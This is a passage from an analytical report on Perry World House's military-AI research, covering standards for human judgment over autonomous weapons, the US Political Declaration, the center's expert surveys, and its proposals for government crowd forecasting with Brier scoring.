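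The 2025 recommendations only partly address Noor's point. Henry and Shattuck want shared centers to offer poorer countries computing credits, open datasets and training, and some of the standards bodies they name have broad membership. But they propose military testing among the United States and its partners, and expect the results to set "de facto norms" for everyone else. Countries outside that group would receive help with AI but have little influence over its military rules.

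### Human judgment or human control?

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many campaigners and governments want to require "meaningful human control" over such weapons. Henry and Shattuck instead explain and adopt the Pentagon's preferred standard, "appropriate human judgment". They argue that militaries have no standard of control for weapons without AI. Someone who fires a homing missile can't necessarily steer it afterwards, but is still responsible for the decision to fire. The Pentagon has used the phrase "appropriate human judgment" since a 2012 directive, four years before the center opened.

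Henry and Shattuck admit that human judgment is "under-specified". A person who approves many computer recommendations without time to think about them is not really exercising judgment. They want militaries to set a required level of confidence for each use, show operators how uncertain a system is, and keep checking its performance after deployment.

People who want binding limits object that "appropriate" lets each military decide how much judgment is enough. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes both calls for a ban or moratorium and the view that states should manage autonomous weapons through their own procedures. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

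Another objection is that a court may find nobody guilty when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target by mistake, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller responds by comparing these mistakes with those people make, and argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues against Heller that the accountability gap is inevitable.

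Participants at the 2019 colloquium had a similar argument. One said that someone who releases a pet tiger into a neighborhood is responsible for what it does, and that AI developers have even less excuse because they designed what they release. Another thought autonomous technology was more like a river polluted by several factories, where a court can divide the damages among them. These comparisons help to decide who should pay compensation, but they don't show that anyone committed a crime.

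*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares individual Israeli and Iranian systems to find the conditions under which meaningful human control survives, weakens or disappears. The study relies on public reporting, so it can't establish everything that operators did, but by examining control in some detail it weakens the claim that the concept is too vague to use. Militaries already accept the judgment standard, which is a practical advantage but also makes its critics doubt that it will restrain militaries.

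Horowitz's work on cheap drones makes the dispute more urgent. In "Battles of Precise Mass", a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay that gives his own views, not the center's, he argued that militaries no longer have to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Commercial electronics and better guidance software let even poor countries and armed groups launch large numbers of accurate attacks, as the war in Ukraine has shown. The essay supports his 2018 suggestion about drone swarms. Jamming gives the owners of such drones a reason to let them finish an attack without a human operator. An agreement between two navies would not cover most of these owners.

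### What cyber norms suggest about AI

The center's main work on cyber is *Cyber Norms Processes at a Crossroads*, which Hoffman, Hollis and Ruhl wrote after the 2019 workshop with Microsoft and the Carnegie Endowment. They studied the many separate efforts to agree on how states should behave in cyberspace, and the workshop's experts assessed each effort individually and all of them together.

By then the UN had two rival negotiating groups, one backed by Washington and the other by Moscow. An independent global commission and the Paris Call, a declaration open to companies as well as states, were also promoting norms. The center's 2019 colloquium report noted that the commission, the Paris Call and a UN expert group all called for protecting critical infrastructure and the basic systems that keep the internet running.

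The CNAS paper treated the failure of cyber codes of conduct as a warning. It attributed that failure to countries moving between competing forums, disagreeing about definitions and, in some cases, not wanting limits on their own behavior. The United States, China and Russia lacked clearly shared interests. The program's case for AI measures depends on governments sharing an interest in preventing accidents, because none gains from a war it did not intend to start.

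### Did the center influence the US declaration?

Henry and Shattuck cite one major policy success, the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which they write "emerged out of conversations" from the center's research. The order of events makes some influence possible.

| Date | Research | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | The Pentagon adopts five principles for AI |
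| September 2020 | Horowitz and colleagues propose confidence-building measures | |
| January 2021 | The CNAS paper suggests a nonbinding code of conduct, and Horowitz and Kahn write to influence Biden | |
| October 2021 | Horowitz and Kahn publish in *The Washington Quarterly* | |
| April 2022 | The center announces Horowitz's leave | Horowitz prepares to join the Pentagon |
| November 2022 | Kahn writes about AI and nuclear weapons | |
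| February 16, 2023 | | The United States issues the declaration |
| November 2023 | | Washington issues a revised version with other countries' support |

The declaration is a nonbinding statement by like-minded countries, a form that closely matches the suggestion in the CNAS paper. Horowitz and Scharre had written that such a statement would have some value even if not every major power joined.

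The declaration's content looks more like the Pentagon's work. Under the Pentagon's 2020 principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the declaration, states should also reduce unintended bias, make systems auditable, define and test their uses, and be able to shut down a system that misbehaves. The declaration omits the more distinctive ideas in the research, which are a hotline, markings for autonomous vehicles and an agreement on incidents. Its first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, a commitment similar to one the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022, but the revised version dropped that clause.

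Henry and Shattuck cite only the declaration itself for their claim, and it does not mention the center. Horowitz is the most likely connection, since he was working on emerging technology at the Pentagon when the government issued the declaration. But he would have brought ideas from CNAS and his earlier career as well as from Perry World House, and the State Department and other officials also contributed to the declaration. The center probably contributed to the thinking behind it, but showing that the center did more would require drafts of the declaration or testimony from officials with no tie to the center.

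The declaration's effects are uncertain. Two weeks after its release, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) urged the United States and China to go beyond unilateral statements and develop measures together. In spring 2026, Horowitz still counted the declaration as an existing measure and said sixty countries had endorsed it. China and Russia have not endorsed it. According to a footnote in the 2025 RAND volume, the State Department had last updated its page on the declaration in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, so the drive for new supporters had probably slowed.

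The center now has money to work directly on the US-China problem. On February 27, 2026, Perry World House (2026) announced a two-year project on confidence-building measures, led by Horowitz and political scientist Fiona Cunningham. It covers nuclear relations between the two countries and the prospects for a shared roadmap on AI and other emerging technologies. The funders, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens, belong to a consortium that reviewed 472 proposals and gave $5.4 million to 12 projects, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House receives $385,000 grant to research future nuclear landscape* (2026). The grant shows that the funders valued the center's work, but it is little evidence of influence on governments. Horowitz and Cunningham have promised recommendations for reducing nuclear risk, and the funding runs until early 2028.

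## What did its surveys and forecasting studies measure?

The center's two conference surveys measured the opinions of a few dozen invited guests, and a larger survey asked AI researchers where they wanted to work. Its forecasting studies mostly measured what officials wanted from a US government system for collecting predictions from large groups of people, and relied on earlier research for evidence that such a system works.

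### What the 2019 guests thought

Perry World House invited attendees of the closed first day of the 2019 colloquium on AI to fill in an anonymous online survey. The 22 respondents had backgrounds in law and ethics, engineering and the social sciences. Each person's answer accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. The head counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, assuming all 22 people answered every question.

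| View | Share | People out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely or very likely to have a significant impact on the global order within 25 years | 82% | 18 |
| The global order had grown weaker over the previous five years | 86% | 19 |
| AI creates more potential for competition than for cooperation | 86% | 19 |
| AI is more likely to enable human rights abuses than to promote freedom and expression | 82% | 18 |
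| China is likely or very likely to overtake the United States in AI research and development within 15 years | Over two-thirds | 16 |

The center called this a pre-colloquium survey, but it ran from August 16 to October 14, and the colloquium ended on September 24. Some guests may have answered after hearing each other's arguments.

The report's text and charts disagree in two places. In one, according to the text, a majority thought transparency, safety and regulation were a more pressing concern for states than keeping a competitive edge, but the chart shows 55% choosing the competitive edge. Either the text or the chart's labels must be wrong. The split was probably 12 people to 10, so one respondent switching sides would have produced a tie. The survey therefore can't show which concern the experts ranked higher.

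The other mismatch concerns the share of respondents who thought an arms race over military uses of AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years. The share is nearly 88% in the text, but the chart's figures add up to 95%. With 22 respondents, 88% is impossible, since 19 would be 86% and 20 would be 91%. The text's figure would fit 14 people out of 16, and the chart's would fit 19 out of 20. Either way, a large majority expected an arms race, but the exact share is unreliable.

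The center also asked guests what time it was on an "AI Doomsday Clock", with midnight standing for a global catastrophe caused by AI. The average answer was about 2:45 p.m., and the center took this to mean that such a catastrophe was a long way off. But the guests seem to have interpreted the question differently from one another. One chose 6:00 a.m. because dirty bombs were a greater worry. Another chose 9:00 p.m. while predicting that AI would not cause doomsday, although the perception of it might. The original Doomsday Clock can't be used to interpret an answer more than nine hours from midnight, because it has never stood more than 17 minutes away.

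### Where AI researchers wanted to work

*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, which Perry World House lists among its technology project's outputs, examines what drives researchers' decisions about where to live and work. Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung, Horowitz and Allan Dafoe worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to survey more than 500 of them. Countries and companies were competing hard for these researchers, and the survey was meant to help explain current and future flows of talent.

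The survey drew more than 500 answers, so each person changes a result by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The researchers were also reporting their own preferences, which they knew better than the colloquium's guests could know the future of the global order. But the survey measured where researchers wanted to move, and moving also takes a job offer and a visa. It predates ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed, so it is a poor guide to where researchers are going now.

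### What the 2025 guests thought

The center surveyed its guests again before the October 2025 conference on AI governance. Henry and Shattuck published the results in an appendix and warned that not everyone answered every question. They don't say how many people responded, but the percentages fit about 13 to 16 answers per question, so each answer accounted for six or seven percentage points.

Seven out of eight respondents said US companies were ahead in designing and building the most advanced AI models. The survey asked separately about AI adoption in the civilian economy, civilian government and national security agencies, because a country could lead in one and lag in another. It also asked whether the US military was adopting AI too quickly or too slowly in back offices, in intelligence and surveillance, and on the battlefield.

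Respondents split evenly on whether international talks about the safety of non-military AI should be combined with talks about military AI, but the conference report says that keeping them separate would be counterproductive. Guests may have changed their minds during the two-day conference, but the survey does not show that most of them held that view when they arrived.

Other questions were about the future:

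- whether a country would field a new lethal autonomous weapon system, and acknowledge it as one, within five years;
- whether major militaries would use AI decision-support tools for most of their operational planning in 2030;
- how long it would take a company to develop something widely recognized as AGI, and which country would get there first.

The answers on AGI timing ranged from two or three years to never.

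The center's two surveys asked different questions of different small groups, both drawn from its own guest lists, so the results don't show a trend. The most similar questions were about China. In 2019 most guests expected it to overtake the United States in AI research by 2034, and in 2025 most said American companies led at the frontier of AI. Both groups could be right, because the first was predicting what would happen by 2034 and the second was describing 2025.

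None of the deadlines in either survey had passed by December 2026. A few questions could be answered "yes" early, for instance if a government announced that it had fielded an autonomous weapon, but they can't be answered "no" until 2030. The 2025 questions will be easier to judge than the 2019 question about a "significant impact" on the global order, because nobody defined that phrase.

Nobody will be able to say how accurate the 2019 forecasts were, because the guests answered in phrases such as "somewhat likely", which can cover a wide range of probabilities. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), the center's researchers Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen report on 25 interviews with policy experts and former analysts, mostly from the US government. Asked what percentage "moderately likely" meant, most interviewees gave a figure between 50% and 75%. US intelligence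 standards have tied such words to numbers since 2015, but "likely" still covers 55% to 80%. The paper urged the government to use explicit percentages, but three years later the center was still asking its conference guests whether an event was "probable" or "improbable".

### What the forecasting papers proposed

*Keeping Score*, the center's 2021 white paper, argued that the US government should gather forecasts from many people and record who turned out to be right. Keeping a record discourages vague language and shows analysts where they went wrong. The 2022 roadmap turned this into advice for a platform that the government had by then announced. Besides explicit percentages, it recommended:

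- building classified and unclassified versions, potentially open to allies;
- putting the platform in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence;
- polling forecasters instead of running a betting market;
- explaining who made each forecast and why;
- writing probabilities into the standards that analysts follow.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. In a prediction poll, each person states a probability and the platform combines them, sometimes giving more weight to people with better records. Ciocca and colleagues preferred polls because markets can reward clever timing as well as accuracy, and because polls are easier to explain to officials. Markets had also met political opposition in 2003, when the Pentagon's research agency quickly shut down its Policy Analysis Market after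 an outcry over betting on national security.

The main evidence for crowd forecasting came from a tournament that the intelligence community's research agency ran from 2010 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the government's classified prediction market by 25 to 30 percent, according to the roadmap, which cites a talk by Philip Tetlock, the team's co-leader.

Earlier government forecasting programs had still failed to last. The roadmap attributes this to researchers who had no clear user in mind, benefits that were less visible to officials than a new aircraft, and the gap between funding an experiment and adopting it. Interviewing possible users about what would make forecasts useful was a sensible response. Most interviewees did not want to force analysts to use the crowd's forecast, but thought that anyone who disagreed with it should explain why.

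### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, the roadmap's interviewees gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within the next five to ten years. A 74% forecast would score about 0.07 if the government adopted one in that time and 0.55 if it didn't, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

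| Forecast | Score if the government adopts a platform | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | (1 − 0.74)² = 0.068 | (0 − 0.74)² = 0.548 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.50)² = 0.250 | (0 − 0.50)² = 0.250 |
| Average of the two, 62% | (1 − 0.62)² = 0.144 | (0 − 0.62)² = 0.384 |

The bolder forecaster scores much better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. But forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect a higher score, which is worse. Someone who believes the chance is 74% can expect a score of about 0.19 by saying so, but 0.26 by claiming to be certain.

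The last row shows why platforms combine forecasts. If the government adopts a platform, the two people's scores average 0.159, and the combined forecast scores 0.144. If it doesn't, their scores average 0.399, and the combined forecast scores 0.384. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so an average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. It doesn't always beat the best of them, as the first person's score of 0.068 shows.

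One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a sensible forecast can look bad after an unlikely event. Platforms therefore score people over many questions. They can also check calibration. In an example from MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain.

### What became of the platform

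At Perry World House's September 2021 colloquium, Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a forecasting platform in 2022. The council produces assessments that draw on all the US intelligence agencies.

In January 2022, Russell announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that Georgetown University's forecasting program was joining a larger effort called INFER. INFER's public site opened the next month with questions about AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Two more platforms were due later that year for federal agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

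A University of Maryland laboratory and a company called Cultivate Labs ran INFER's public site with a grant from Open Philanthropy, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), although the roadmap lists INFER as a National Intelligence Council program. Open Philanthropy had also paid for the center's two forecasting papers.

RAND took over the program in 2024 and renamed it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's announcement (2024) mentioned classified government sites only as something INFER had hoped to add. The program was still running in May 2025, when RAND (2025) promoted it to decision-makers, but it has since closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative now keeps a read-only archive of 298 scored questions and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

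Outside organizations built the public part of the plan and ran it for more than three years. The classified part probably never became routine. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. The memo says that attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis had failed, largely because of internal politics. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still arguing for a closer fit between forecasting and the methods analysts already use, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

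The interviewees' 74% forecast remains open until 2032, when its ten-year period ends. Even then, it will be hard to score because the question didn't define adoption. INFER could have counted as adoption in 2022 under a loose definition, but not under one that required the government to run and use the platform itself.

Britain got further with its government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, which had attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries by April 2021. Ciocca and colleagues offered it as a possible model, but the numbers they cite measure participation, not accuracy. In February 2023, INFER (2023) announced that the American and British crowds would forecast the same science and technology questions so the two programs could compare results.

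### When the forecasters are machines

Both of the center's papers were based on the assumption that good crowd forecasts need a crowd of people. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems also make probability forecasts and compete in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

An agency could now get forecasts on hundreds of questions from a machine and avoid one of the hardest parts of the center's plan, persuading busy analysts to log in. It would still have to write questions that matter to policymakers, express the answers as percentages and score their accuracy. It would also lose some of the benefit the center had hoped for, because analysts don't get better at forecasting by reading a machine's answers.

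Combining AI forecasts may also help less than combining human ones, because averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes, and systems built on similar models may make the same ones. A government might therefore do better with a mix of human and AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by experts, an online community and AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasoning. Publishing that reasoning partly addresses a concern in the roadmap that officials won't trust a forecast if they can't see how it was made.
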